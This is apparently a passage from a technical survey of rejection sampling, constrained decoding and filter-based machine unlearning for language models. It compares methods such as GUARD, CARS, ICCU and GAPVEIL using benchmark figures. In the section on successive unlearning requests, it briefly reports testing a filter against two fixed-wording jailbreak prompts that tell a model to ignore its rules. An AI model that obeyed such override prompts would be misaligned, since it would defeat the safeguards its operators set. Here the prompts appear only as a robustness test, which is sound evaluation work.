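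Experiments show that training can greatly reduce the variety of a model's outputs. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studied very simple language models that choose each token based only on the one before it. With a weak KL penalty, training raised the share of valid outputs to 99.6%, but entropy fell to 0.23 and the total variation distance from the target distribution reached 0.70. Another model of the same type could have come within 0.36. However, the model with the lowest KL divergence from the target produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

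The loss of variety can also spread from one prompt to another. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) counted the different answers that models gave to reasoning questions. After reinforcement learning, the models gave fewer different answers on average, even to questions that they had never answered correctly and so had never been rewarded for. On those questions, the narrower range only made the models less likely to find a right answer.

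Best-of-n has been found to work less well after reinforcement learning when n is large. To address this, *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) proposes training the model for the best result in a group of draws instead of the average result. A stronger KL penalty also helps, but in *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) it lowered the reward while increasing diversity. Adding a bonus for novelty increased diversity at the same penalty strength without lowering the quality scores, so diversity doesn't depend only on the strength of the penalty.

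Some studies found little or no harmful loss of variety. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025), DPO and GRPO both raised the reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct without a collapse in the number of answers that differed in ways relevant to the task. That model had already been through preference training, so it may have lost some variety before the experiment. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites work in which preference-trained models kept more variety than others when the researchers counted only high-quality answers. A base model can produce a wide range of answers but few good ones for a filter to choose from.

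## When acceptable outputs are rare: fine-tuning first, then rejecting

If a base model rarely produces acceptable outputs, a filter preserves their variety but takes many draws to find each one. Fine-tuning can make acceptable outputs common, but it can't guarantee that every output passes. GUARD, the method of Kim and colleagues, combines the two. It fine-tunes a copy of the base model to produce acceptable outputs more often, then uses that copy as the proposal and rejects any draw that fails the test. Every returned output passes, and the average number of draws can fall from hundreds to two or three, but the outputs no longer follow the filtered distribution g exactly.

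### Why training alone can't replace the filter

Fine-tuning can't remove an output completely because language models compute token probabilities with a function called softmax. Softmax raises e to the power of each token's score and divides each result by their sum, so no probability is ever exactly zero. Kim and colleagues also expect fine-tuning on texts that lack a word to be an inefficient way to remove it, because those texts contain no signal that the word is a mistake.

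Deleting a token from the options at each step does bring its probability to zero, but it also distorts the distribution, as with the ban on "malaria". *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a model that writes 0s and 1s with equal probability, under the rule that at least one digit must be 0. With three digits, seven of the eight strings pass, and g gives each of them a probability of 1/7. A program that enforces the rule digit by digit intervenes only when the first two digits are 11, by forcing the third to be 0. It therefore produces 110 a quarter of the time and each of the other six strings an eighth of the time.

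Forcing a model to include something can distort the distribution much more. In one test, Kim and colleagues had a model generate 29 tokens, then added "amazing" as the thirtieth if the word hadn't already appeared. Every text passed on the first draw, but the KL divergence of g from this sampler was 6.06 nats, almost the same as its divergence from the unmodified base model (−log 0.0023, or 6.07 nats). The word appears naturally in only about one in 435 of the sampler's texts, no more often than in the base model's, and nearly all the others have it added at the end.

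A better token-by-token model might anticipate the rule from the first word, but Kim and colleagues prove that no efficient model can do this perfectly in every case, assuming that P differs from NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most polynomially with their size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe the two differ, but nobody has proved it.

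The proof uses a base model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a detector that checks the solution. Under g, a text can begin with a given puzzle only if that puzzle has a solution. If an efficient token-by-token model matched g exactly, the product of the probabilities it gives to a puzzle's tokens would be positive for a solvable puzzle and zero for an unsolvable one. Computing this product would be a fast way to decide whether such puzzles are solvable, which is impossible if P differs from NP.

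The theorem doesn't apply to every rule. For example, if the rule only fixes how a text begins, the model can start from that beginning and continue normally, and its output follows g. The proof also depends on the difference between zero and a very small probability, so it doesn't rule out a trained model coming close to g. GUARD trains the model to get close to g, then rejects any outputs that still break the rule.

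### How the proposal affects speed and closeness

Let q be the proposal's distribution, A the share of its draws that pass, and g′ the distribution of the outputs after rejection. For every accepted output, q(y) = A·g′(y). Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

KL(g||q) = KL(g||g′) − log A.

The first term on the right measures how far the final outputs are from g, and the second measures how many draws the system wastes. Neither can be negative, so a small KL(g||q) guarantees that both are small. If the proposal is the base model, the first term is zero and the whole divergence comes from wasted draws. In the experiment with "amazing", training reduced KL(g||q) from 6.07 nats to about 1.51, with 0.63 from the first term and 0.88 from the second.

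Minimizing KL(g||q) suits a proposal whose outputs will be filtered. This divergence becomes large when the proposal rarely produces outputs that are likely under g, but it penalizes the proposal less for producing outputs that fail. The filter can remove those failures, but it can't restore outputs that the proposal no longer produces. Reinforcement learning usually minimizes the reverse, KL(q||g), which penalizes missing outputs less. Kruszewski and colleagues tested training objectives ranging between the two directions. On proofs in Lean, objectives close to KL(g||q) solved the most problems within 256 attempts, while those close to reinforcement learning did best on the first attempt. Objectives close to KL(g||q) are therefore more useful when a system redraws after failures.

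The simplest way to reduce KL(g||q) is to draw texts from the base model, keep those that pass and fine-tune on them. With an acceptance rate of 0.0023, however, 800,000 draws yield only about 1,840 training texts. Kim and colleagues got better results with distributional policy gradient (DPG), which draws from the current proposal instead. It raises the probability of each accepted text by an amount proportional to g(y)/q(y), so the increase is largest for the texts that the proposal most underproduces. As the proposal improves, more of its draws pass, which gives DPG more texts to train on.

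DPG still starts slowly when almost no draws pass. Kim and colleagues therefore took the first 10,000 draws from the base model with an added instruction, "Next sentence should contain 'amazing'", and fine-tuned the proposal on those that passed before starting DPG. For the same total number of draws, this gave a higher acceptance rate and less distortion than fine-tuning on accepted texts from the base model.

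### A required word and a happy ending

The first experiment used Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion weights, to write texts of 30 tokens that had to contain "amazing". The second used GPT-2, an older and smaller model further trained on five-sentence stories. It received two gloomy opening sentences, such as "My uncle couldn't afford health care. He got sick last year." The story's last sentence had to score above 0.98 for joy on an emotion classifier.

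| | Required word | Happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| Draws used for training | 800,000 | 1.5 million |
| Acceptance rate of the base model | 0.0023 | 0.005 |
| Acceptance rate of the proposal | 0.416 | 0.306 |
| Draws per output before and after | 435, then 2.4 | 200, then 3.3 |

Acceptance rose about 180-fold in the first experiment and 60-fold in the second. The stories used only five openings, so the result is weak evidence of how well one proposal would handle thousands of different prompts. The test also checked only the mood of the last sentence, so a story could pass with an ending that didn't fit. One accepted story about a badly behaved boy named Mike ends by thanking someone for a gift to the narrator's son.

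The distortion in the first experiment, 0.63 nats, is much smaller than the original 6.07 but not negligible. A typical text from g is therefore about half as likely under GUARD as it should be (e^−0.63 ≈ 0.53), and other acceptable texts must be too common.

An operator can reduce this distortion by rejecting more. Quasi-rejection sampling accepts an output that passes the test with probability min(1, g(y)/(b·q(y))), where the operator chooses the constant b. Verine and colleagues proved that a rule of this form is optimal for GANs on a limited budget. Kim and colleagues tried quasi-rejection sampling on a deliberately poor proposal, with a distortion of about 2 nats, and tracked where "amazing" appeared in the text. Halving the divergence in the word's position took 1.36 times as many draws as plain GUARD, and cutting it to a tenth took almost ten times as many. Another standard method,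 a random walk among accepted texts, needed 10 and 50 times as many for the same two reductions.

### Does rejection reduce diversity?

These experiments also test the claim that rejection gives less diverse outputs than fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues compared exact rejection from the base model, rejection from the fine-tuned proposal, and rejection from the base model with an added instruction. They measured diversity with Self-BLEU, the average overlap in word sequences between each text and the others in a group of 100, and with the similarity in meaning between pairs of texts. Lower numbers mean more diversity on both measures.

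| | Exact rejection | Fine-tuned proposal | Prompted proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required word: overlap in two-word sequences | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.438 |
| Required word: overlap in five-word sequences | 0.032 | 0.040 | 0.156 |
| Required word: similarity in meaning | 0.365 | 0.372 | 0.488 |
| Happy ending: overlap in two-word sequences | 0.744 | 0.753 | 0.827 |
| Happy ending: overlap in five-word sequences | 0.337 | 0.344 | 0.554 |
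| Happy ending: similarity in meaning | 0.876 | 0.868 | 0.956 |

Exact rejection was about as diverse as rejection from the fine-tuned proposal. It did slightly better on all the overlap scores, but the researchers give no margins of error. Both were clearly more diverse than the prompted version. Since all three methods reject every text that fails, the prompted version's lower diversity must come from its instruction.

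The sampled texts show how the instruction narrows the range of outputs. With exact rejection and with the fine-tuned proposal, "amazing" appears fairly evenly throughout the text. Samples from the fine-tuned proposal include a company's advertisement and an offer of a trip to Uzbekistan. The prompted model tends to use the word early and then write something generic. Its stories also turn cheerful abruptly, while those from g and from the fine-tuned proposal do so gradually. Prompting is the easiest way to raise the acceptance rate, but a filter can't correct these distortions because all these texts pass it.

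### When training pays for itself

Training the proposal for "amazing" took 800,000 draws. Each output then needs 2.4 draws instead of 435, a saving of about 432. Training therefore pays for itself after

800,000 / 432 ≈ 1,850 outputs.

For the happy endings, 1.5 million training draws save about 197 draws per story, so the break-even point is around 7,600 stories.

Fine-tuning first saves far less when most outputs are already acceptable. At an acceptance rate of 98%, exact rejection takes 1.02 draws per output, so even a perfect proposal could save only 0.02 draws per output. It would have to generate about 39 million outputs to save the same 800,000 draws that training used. At 50% acceptance, a perfect proposal saves one draw per output, so it would need 800,000 outputs.

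These figures include only draws, not the computation for gradient steps, which update the weights. Including that computation would raise every break-even point. The figures also assume that the test stays the same. If the operator changes the required word, the old proposal is of little use, whereas a plain filter needs only the new word to search for. But an operator who can't make users wait for 435 draws may prefer to train the proposal even for a few hundred outputs.

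### Making rejection cheaper without training

CARS (constrained adaptive rejection sampling), the exact method of Parys and colleagues from the first section, can be used when a program can detect failures in unfinished text. Suppose the model must write sums such as 1+0+1, using only the digits 0 and 1, and instead writes "0++". An older adaptive method excludes only that beginning from later draws. CARS also excludes every other invalid token the model could have chosen at each position, such as a plus sign at the start. With the probabilities in Parys and colleagues' example, the older method removes about 9% of the model's total probability and CARS removes nearly two thirds, all of it from texts that would have failed.

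Parys and colleagues measured the savings on several tasks. To produce 100 valid molecules in a chemical text notation, plain rejection needed 793 draws on average, the older adaptive method 220 and CARS 183. For SQL database queries, CARS reduced the average from 2.06 draws per valid query to 1.11. For XML data files, it produced 100 valid examples in 440 draws, while plain rejection failed to produce that many in 2,000. Deleting invalid tokens at each step needs only one draw per text, but because of its distortion, only 52.5% of the SQL queries it produced gave the right answer, compared with 57.8% for CARS.

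CARS works best when the rule allows few tokens at each position and plain rejection accepts fewer than about half of its draws. It can exclude little when a text can still turn out valid until near the end. For example, when the rule requires "amazing", the word could still appear in almost any unfinished text. Training a proposal is more useful for such rules. CARS also failed on some strict formats. In one test with scripts for database software, no exact method produced 100 valid scripts from the Qwen models in 2,000 draws.

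Other methods only approximate g. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* presents one that starts with a valid text, cuts it at some point and rewrites the rest while deleting invalid tokens. Repeating this brings the distribution closer to g. Parys and colleagues used ten steps, which took ten generations per text, and the distribution was still further from g than that of CARS on the molecules and SQL queries.

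#### Rejecting single tokens

Lipkin and colleagues apply rejection to tokens instead of whole texts. Their program draws a next token, checks it, and, if it is invalid, removes it from the options and draws again. This gives the same distribution as checking every token in the vocabulary, often more than 100,000, but typically requires only two or three checks. On a task that required strings to match a pattern, the program took 0.13 seconds per string instead of 6.91, with no loss of accuracy.

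By itself, this makes token deletion faster but doesn't correct its distortion. To correct it, the method gives each text a weight. Let Z be the total probability that the model gives to valid tokens at a given step. Deleting the invalid tokens divides the probability of each valid one by Z, so the probability of a complete text is divided by the product of its Z values. Using that product as the text's weight cancels the distortion. In the example with three digits, Z is 1 at every step except after 11, where it is 1/2. Deletion therefore doubles the probability of 110, and the string's weight of 1/2 offsets this.

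Computing Z would require checking every token again, so the program estimates it. After finding a valid token, it keeps drawing until it finds a second one, then calculates

estimate of Z = (1 − s)/(n + 1),

where s is the total probability of the tokens it rejected before the first success and n is the number it rejected in both rounds. The estimate is correct on average. The program writes several texts in parallel and regularly uses the weights to copy promising ones and drop unpromising ones. The results approach g as the number of parallel texts grows.

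With five parallel texts, the weights raised accuracy from 78% to 90% on JSON files and from 18% to 53% on formal descriptions of a planning goal. Plain rejection with ten complete drafts reached 85% on the JSON files and 21% on the planning goals. The weights made no difference on molecules, and generating the JSON files took about three times as long with them.

Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out another problem with token deletion, which commercial systems use widely. A model can keep opening brackets, each of them valid, until it runs out of space to close them. To prevent this, they delete any token after which no valid ending fits in the remaining length. They also train a much simpler statistical model to imitate the language model, and use it to estimate how likely a valid ending is after each token.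 Choosing tokens with these estimates brought the output close to g with far fewer parallel texts.

#### Going back a few tokens

Botta and colleagues give an extreme example of how many model calls early checks can save. Suppose that only one string of ten binary digits is acceptable and the model chooses every digit at random. Rejecting complete strings takes 10,240 calls to the model on average, while rejecting one digit at a time takes 20. The second figure assumes a perfect detector for unfinished text.

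Real detectors may flag a mistake only several tokens after the model makes it, so Botta and colleagues let the program backtrack. When a small classifier predicts that the text contains a mistake, the program erases the last four tokens, replaces them with the model's most likely choices and resumes random sampling, up to four times. They tested this by asking CodeLlama, a language model for programming, for 800 test cases for a simple function. With backtracking, it produced distinct, correct test cases for 71.4% of the requests, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling method. The standard errors were 1.1 and 4.2 points, so the difference could be due to chance.

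Backtracking gave a clearer result with small models that completed sequences of brackets, where it reduced the number of errors on 10,000 unusual prompts from 462 to 200. It also produced more distinct correct test cases per call to CodeLlama than the alternatives did. But the method doesn't sample from g, and it can return an invalid text once it has used up its four attempts. It suits tasks such as writing test cases, where the user wants many good outputs and can discard a few bad ones.

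### Fine-tuning on accepted outputs

Developers often use rejection only to collect training data. They sample from the base model, keep the best outputs, fine-tune on them and use the new model without a filter. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* groups several such methods under the name GRAFT and shows how they relate to reinforcement learning. If each output y is accepted with probability a(y), the accepted outputs follow a distribution proportional to p(y)·a(y). This distribution is also the optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty when the reward divided by the penalty strength equals log a(y), and with a yes-or-no test it is g.

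Selecting training images by rejection is particularly useful for diffusion models. It has the effect of a KL penalty but doesn't require the probability of a finished image, which is too hard to compute for an ordinary KL penalty. However, this equivalence applies to the training data, whose distribution the fine-tuned model only approximates.

The researchers also developed a variant, P-GRAFT, that trains the model only for the early, noisier steps and lets the original model finish the image. The early steps are easier to learn, but it is harder to tell from a noisy image whether the final result will be good. They tested both methods on Stable Diffusion 2, training on the ten images out of every 100 that scored highest for matching their prompts. The average score rose from 66.9 to 70.5 with GRAFT and 71.9 with P-GRAFT, while a reinforcement learning method lowered it to 65.7. Selecting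 the top tenth at run time would have required generating ten images for every one returned.

Fine-tuning on accepted outputs also moved models away from their original distribution. On page layouts, GRAFT reduced misalignment from 0.094 to 0.064 but worsened FID from 8.3 to 10.7. P-GRAFT reduced misalignment further, to 0.053, and worsened FID less, to 9.9. For molecules, the researchers removed duplicates from the training data to keep the model from producing mostly a few common structures.

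This kind of training can achieve little when most outputs are already acceptable, as the molecule results show. The base model produced stable molecules 90.5% of the time. GRAFT raised this to 90.8%, a difference within the margin of error, while P-GRAFT reached 92.6% with one-ninth as many samples. When nine in ten outputs pass, the accepted ones look much like the base model's usual outputs, so training on them teaches the model little about what to avoid. A filter using the same stability test would return only stable molecules, and would need an average of 1.10 draws for each one from the base model or 1.08 from the P-GRAFT model.

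## Unlearning in language models: filters compared with changed weights

A model that has memorized someone's personal details can reveal them in many different answers, and that person may have a legal right to make the developer erase them. Machine unlearning is the task of making a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. In the standard setup, described by Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, the data to remove make up the forget set, and the rest of the training data make up the retain set. The ideal result is the model that training from scratch on the retain set alone would produce. Retraining a large model for every request takes too much computation, so researchers look for ways to approximate that result with less.

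Most unlearning methods fine-tune the model. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make text from the forget set less likely. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, explain that this can badly damage the model's other abilities, so later methods usually train on the retain set as well. A filter leaves the weights unchanged and blocks questions or answers about the material to be forgotten.

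Much of this research uses three benchmarks. TOFU consists of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. Because the authors don't exist, the model can't have learned about them anywhere else. WMDP has multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, which stand in for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system. A successful method reduces the score to about 25%, the result of guessing, without lowering the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MUSE tests the removal of news articles and books.

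### Prompts and filters as a baseline

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024), in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, tested how far simple prompts and filters could match fine-tuning. They assumed that users see only the system's answers and ask ordinary questions without trying to trick it. After a rejection, their filters return a refusal or tell the model to answer wrongly. They don't draw another sample, because a model that has memorized a fact would probably repeat it.

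The first task was to forget the Harry Potter books. An earlier project had fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for this, and GPT-4 graded the answers to 300 questions for familiarity with the books, from 0 to 5. Thaker and colleagues told the unmodified model to answer as if it had never known the books. This halved its familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it further. The same instruction worked better on larger models, and GPT-4 with the instruction scored lower than any of the fine-tuned models. However, the instruction also reduced Llama-2-7B's accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 57.7% to 18.9%, while fine-tuning reduced it only to 55.7%.

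On TOFU, the instruction had no effect, so the researchers filtered the answers instead. They asked GPT-4 or an ordinary Llama-2-7B whether an answer contained information about any of the listed authors, trained a small classifier, or searched for the authors' names. The table gives the share of questions about forgotten authors that each system refused, followed by the share of questions about other authors that it answered correctly.

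| Filter | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95%, 99.8% | 97.5%, 99.6% | 92.2%, 99.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 82.5%, 75.3% | 99.5%, 9.9% | 92.5%, 21.2% |
| Trained classifier | 97%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 97%, 93% |
| Name search | 100%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 92%, 100% |

Llama-2-7B caught nearly every answer about the ten forgotten authors only because it flagged almost everything. The name search was among the best filters because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, which is a weakness of the benchmark. Real removal requests are harder because an answer can identify a person without naming them. Thaker and colleagues had no fine-tuning results on the same measures, so this test doesn't directly compare filters with changed weights.

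WMDP allows a direct comparison between filtering and two unlearning methods that change the weights, SSD and RMU. Its answers are single letters, so an output filter has nothing to examine, and the researchers filtered the questions instead. They asked Llama-2-7B whether a question was about topics such as biology or computer science and, if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question was on topic but unsuitable, they told the answering model to give a random incorrect answer.

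| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU, all subjects | MMLU, virology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% | 52.4% |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 38.0% |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 25.9% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% | 41.6% |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% | 48.2% |

The filter clearly beat SSD overall, but RMU removed much more of the biology and cybersecurity knowledge than the filter did. The filter's lead over RMU in chemistry means little, because RMU's score there is the same as the unmodified model's. RMU also lowered the score to chance in virology, a neighboring subject that the model was supposed to retain, while the filter lowered it much less.

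The filter let most of the dangerous questions reach the model unchanged. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.7% to 47.5%. This means the filter flagged only about a quarter of them if the model got every flagged question wrong, or about 42% if the model did as well as guessing on those.

Thaker and colleagues present these filters as a baseline to test before trusting a method that needs more compute, and say the filters aren't a universal solution. If a name search scores as well on a benchmark as a method that changes the weights, the benchmark provides no evidence that changing them was worthwhile. The researchers also expected filters to become slower and less accurate as removal requests increased, which might give fine-tuning an advantage.

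### Many requests in succession

Removal requests arrive throughout a model's life, and later results suggest that fine-tuning handles repeated requests less well than filters do. *FIT to Forget* (2026) attributes the problem to overlapping requests that repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, training that becomes unstable over many rounds, and broad updates that change parts of the model unrelated to the request.

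In *ICCU*, Pan and Wang (2026) built a filter for successive unlearning requests. For each request, their system groups similar questions from the forget set and has a language model write a short rule describing each group. When a user asks a question, the system measures how close it is in meaning to the stored groups. If it isn't close to any, the model answers normally. Otherwise, a language model reads the rules for the three nearest groups and decides whether to refuse. A new unlearning request only adds rules, so it never requires training.

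In the longest test, the system received 20 unlearning requests one after another, each covering five TOFU authors. After the last request, it refused between 93% and 100% of the questions in each one. The refusal rate for each earlier request changed by no more than two percentage points as later requests arrived. False alarms on the remaining 100 authors rose from 2% after the first request to 5% after the twentieth. By then the system held 400 rules for 2,000 forgotten questions.

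Pan and Wang also retested two of the earlier filters on questions instead of answers. With Llama-3-8B, the prompted filter refused only 50.7% of questions about the 20 forgotten authors and wrongly refused 14.8% of questions about the other authors. The trained classifier appeared perfect until they reworded or translated the questions. In the next table, the first number in each pair is the share of questions about the forgotten authors that the filter refused, and the second is the false alarm rate.

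| Questions | Trained classifier | ICCU |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100%, 0% | 92.5%, 0.6% |
| Reworded | 92.0%, 0.2% | 94.0%, 1.4% |
| French | 49.2%, 0.1% | 93.8%, 1.8% |
| Russian | 11.3%, 0.2% | 94.5%, 4.9% |
| Chinese | 6.7%, 0.6% | 90.7%, 27.7% |

The classifier had learned from labelled questions of both kinds, and its perfect score was partly due to fitting them closely. ICCU held up better because it compares questions using a multilingual model, although its false alarms in Chinese would be a serious problem for Chinese speakers. Two standard jailbreaks, prompts that tell a model to ignore its rules, didn't reduce ICCU's refusals. Both used fixed wording, so the test is weak evidence about attackers who adapt their prompts.

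On WMDP, Pan and Wang compared the filter with fine-tuning after successive requests to forget biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The base model, Qwen3-14B, scored 74.7% on MMLU before unlearning. It scored 73.1% with the filter, 61.9% after O³, a method designed for successive requests, 59.9% after RMU, and 23.9% after gradient ascent. The filter and O³ both brought accuracy on all three WMDP subjects close to the level of guessing, while RMU left it between 39.9% and 46.1%. RMU lowered the MMLU score of a second model, Llama-3-8B, much further, from 60.6% to 26.4%. In the earlier comparison, RMU had lowered MMLU by only one point. The base models and training settings differed between the two comparisons, so the successive rounds may not explain the whole gap.

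Methods that change the weights are also improving. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) restricts each update so that it disturbs earlier removals as little as possible, and reports better general performance without weaker forgetting. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method lost performance more slowly over successive TOFU requests than the methods it was compared with. Filters can still act on removal requests faster. The filter in *CURaTE* (2026) stores a numerical summary of each request and compares every prompt with these summaries, so a removal takes effect as soon as the request arrives.

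### An unlearned copy as the detector

A fine-tuned model that has lost some of its general ability can still be useful as a detector. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) describes GAPVEIL, which uses the original model to write answers and keeps a copy that has gone through unlearning. If the original gives an answer a high probability and the copy gives it a very low one, the answer probably contains material the copy was trained to forget.

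Write p for the original model's probabilities and u for the copy's. Each token has a gap,

log p(token) − log u(token),

where both probabilities take the question and the preceding tokens into account. The score G(x,y) is the average gap over the tokens of answer y to question x. The program accepts the answer if G is at most a threshold τ. This resembles a rule for avoiding copyrighted text that the next section covers.

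The score works only if unlearning has changed the copy's probabilities for the forgotten answers, and some methods hardly change them. For those methods, Tiwary and colleagues add a training stage called GAPWIDEN, which raises the average gap on the forget set to at least 6 nats and keeps the gap on the retain set close to zero. A gap of 6 nats makes a typical token about 400 times less likely under the copy (e⁶ ≈ 403). For each method, the experiments used whichever of four related scores best separated the two sets.

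The researchers chose the threshold that maximized

0.85 · (share of forget-set answers rejected) + 0.15 · (share of retain-set answers accepted).

This weights a percentage point of misses almost six times as heavily as a percentage point of false alarms. Because the score is an average, a short leak in a long answer can also pass. If one revealing token out of 40 has a gap of 20 and the others have a gap of 0, the average is 0.5, so the answer would pass if the threshold were 1.

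#### Why plain rejection fails on the forgotten questions

If the program drew every new answer from the original model, the accepted answers would follow the filtered distribution g exactly, and a question x would take 1/A(x) draws on average. For an ordinary question, the two models nearly agree, so the gap is close to zero, A(x) is close to 1, and the first draft is almost always accepted.

For a question about forgotten material, the detector rejects the answers the original model is most likely to give. TOFU models often reproduce their training answers word for word. If a model does this in 999 of 1,000 draws and the detector accepts everything else, A(x) is 0.001 and the program needs 1,000 draws on average.

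GAPVEIL therefore changes the proposal after each rejection. It collects the content words of the rejected draft and sets their probability to zero in the next draft. It doesn't ban common words such as "the", punctuation or words from the question, because a sensible reply still needs them. It redrafts up to three times and returns the first draft that passes or, if none does, the one with the smallest gap.

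This saves many draws, but the answers no longer follow g. An acceptable answer becomes impossible if it shares a content word with a rejected draft. The model may also begin a sentence that needs a banned word and have to finish it some other way, just as deleting "malaria" led to sentences about other diseases. The fallback also departs from g, because it can return an answer that failed the test, and such an answer has zero probability under g.

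#### Results across eleven methods

Tiwary and colleagues applied their procedure to model copies produced by eleven unlearning methods. The forget score is the share of important words in the true answer that don't reappear in the system's answer. The retain score is the share that do reappear when the question is about material the model should keep. The concealment score measures whether an outsider can tell from the answers which people or topics the model has been made to forget, from 0 if the answers reveal this completely to 1 if they give no clue. Each cell gives the average for the unlearned models alone, then the average with the full procedure.

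| Benchmark | Forget score | Retain score | Concealment score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 20 authors | 0.904, then 0.927 | 0.631, then 0.955 | 0.753, then 0.993 |
| RWKU, 20 famous people | 0.850, then 0.812 | 0.601, then 0.686 | 0.927, then 1.000 |
| MUSE, news | 0.575, then 0.887 | 0.569, then 0.380 | 0.769, then 0.833 |
| MUSE, books | 0.760, then 0.917 | 0.420, then 0.400 | 0.843, then 0.902 |

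The TOFU and RWKU results are for models with eight billion weights, and the MUSE results are for one with seven billion. On TOFU, the procedure raised the retain score for seven of the eleven methods and lowered it by at most 0.02 for the other four. Ten of the eleven then scored between 0.96 and 0.98, because the undamaged original model wrote the answers. The eleventh scored only 0.016 by itself, but its copy was still a good enough detector to raise the score to 0.778.

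Adding GAPVEIL to RMU raised its concealment score from 0.476 to 0.982 but lowered its forget score from 0.969 to 0.941 and its retain score from 0.993 to 0.973. An operator who doesn't mind if outsiders can tell what the model has forgotten would have done better on this test with RMU and no filter.

Tiwary and colleagues attribute the lower retain scores on MUSE to overlap between the forget and retain sets, which share names, phrases and themes, so the detector also rejects answers the system should keep. The threshold was chosen with a heavy penalty on misses, which probably adds to these false alarms. After a false alarm, the next draft can't use the words of the correct answer.

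The forget score may also overstate how well GAPVEIL forgets, because the program bans words from rejected drafts and the score measures whether the words of the true answer reappear. In one example, the original model's answer is that an invented author's books are key resources in health science courses. GAPVEIL's answer, that her works are widely used as textbooks, changes most of the words but keeps the central fact. In another, the original model correctly places a geologist at the University of Karachi, and GAPVEIL's answer is that she isn't tied to any educational institution. Such a false statement could harm a real person more than a refusal would.

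If a system answers questions about most people but refuses to answer questions about one, anyone can guess that this person asked for removal. Thaker and colleagues count refusals as an advantage of filters over fine-tuned models, which were more likely to invent answers in their tests. GAPVEIL gives up that advantage to hide the removal request.

### Rejecting drafts within a calibrated budget

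GAPVEIL fixes the limit at three redrafts, whereas *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) chooses the limit from data. Its detector is a second language model, the verifier, which scores each answer according to written instructions about what to conceal. If the score is too low, the program shows the answering model its earlier draft and the verifier's reasons, and asks for a new one. The researchers found independent draws inefficient, again because few of them pass. Feedback changes the proposal distribution, as word suppression does, so these answers don't follow g either.

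The program sets the limit by counting how many drafts it needs for each of a set of calibration prompts. With 99 calibration prompts and a target of 90%, the limit is the 90th smallest count. If a new prompt comes from the same source, its count is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the counts are ranked, so it falls within the limit at least 90% of the time. This argument, known as conformal prediction, does not depend on how the model works.

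The guarantee is an average over prompts, so a system could meet it by handling nine prompts in ten perfectly and revealing the information on every attempt at the tenth. It also covers only prompts like the ones used for calibration, which an attacker has no reason to send. If the verifier is wrong 5% of the time, the guarantee falls from 90% to 85%. Even 90% allows failure on one prompt in ten, which is a low standard for private information and much worse than the story filter's residual rate of about 1 in 38,000 on ordinary prompts. When the limit runs out, the program returns its best draft so far, although refusing would be safer.

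Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested ten pairs of answering models and verifiers on questions about famous people. A separate language model graded the answers from 0 to 10. The average score was 6.1 when the answering models had only an instruction not to reveal the information, and 9.0 when a verifier was added. The process took 2.7 drafts on average, ranging from 1.4 to 5.0 across the pairs. Each draft also needs a call to the verifier, which adds more computation, but an operator can add a removal request by editing the verifier's instructions.

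### Whether suppression counts as removal

None of these filters removes anything from the original model. With GAPVEIL, for example, the original model still contains the data to be deleted and generates every answer. A developer can show that the unlearned copy differs sharply from the original on that data, which Tiwary and colleagues offer as evidence of deletion. But anyone who obtained the weights of both models could use the differences between them to help identify and extract the data. The researchers warn that using the method on a model with public weights would carry severe privacy risks.

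Ren and colleagues divide unlearning methods into those that aim to remove knowledge and those that aim to suppress it. They suggest that suppression may be enough for harmful knowledge, while data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, lets people ask for their personal data to be erased, for example after they withdraw consent. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) argues that output filters are unlikely to achieve perfect legal compliance. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* objects on technical grounds that a detector makes mistakes and that anyone with the base weights can still recover the information.

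Others define success by what users can get the system to reveal. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) requires only that the probability of exposing the forgotten knowledge stays very low for every question and that the model keeps its general ability. Thaker and colleagues defend this view for models that users can reach only through a company's servers. They add that if a company released the weights before the removal request, changing its own copy doesn't change the copies other people already have.

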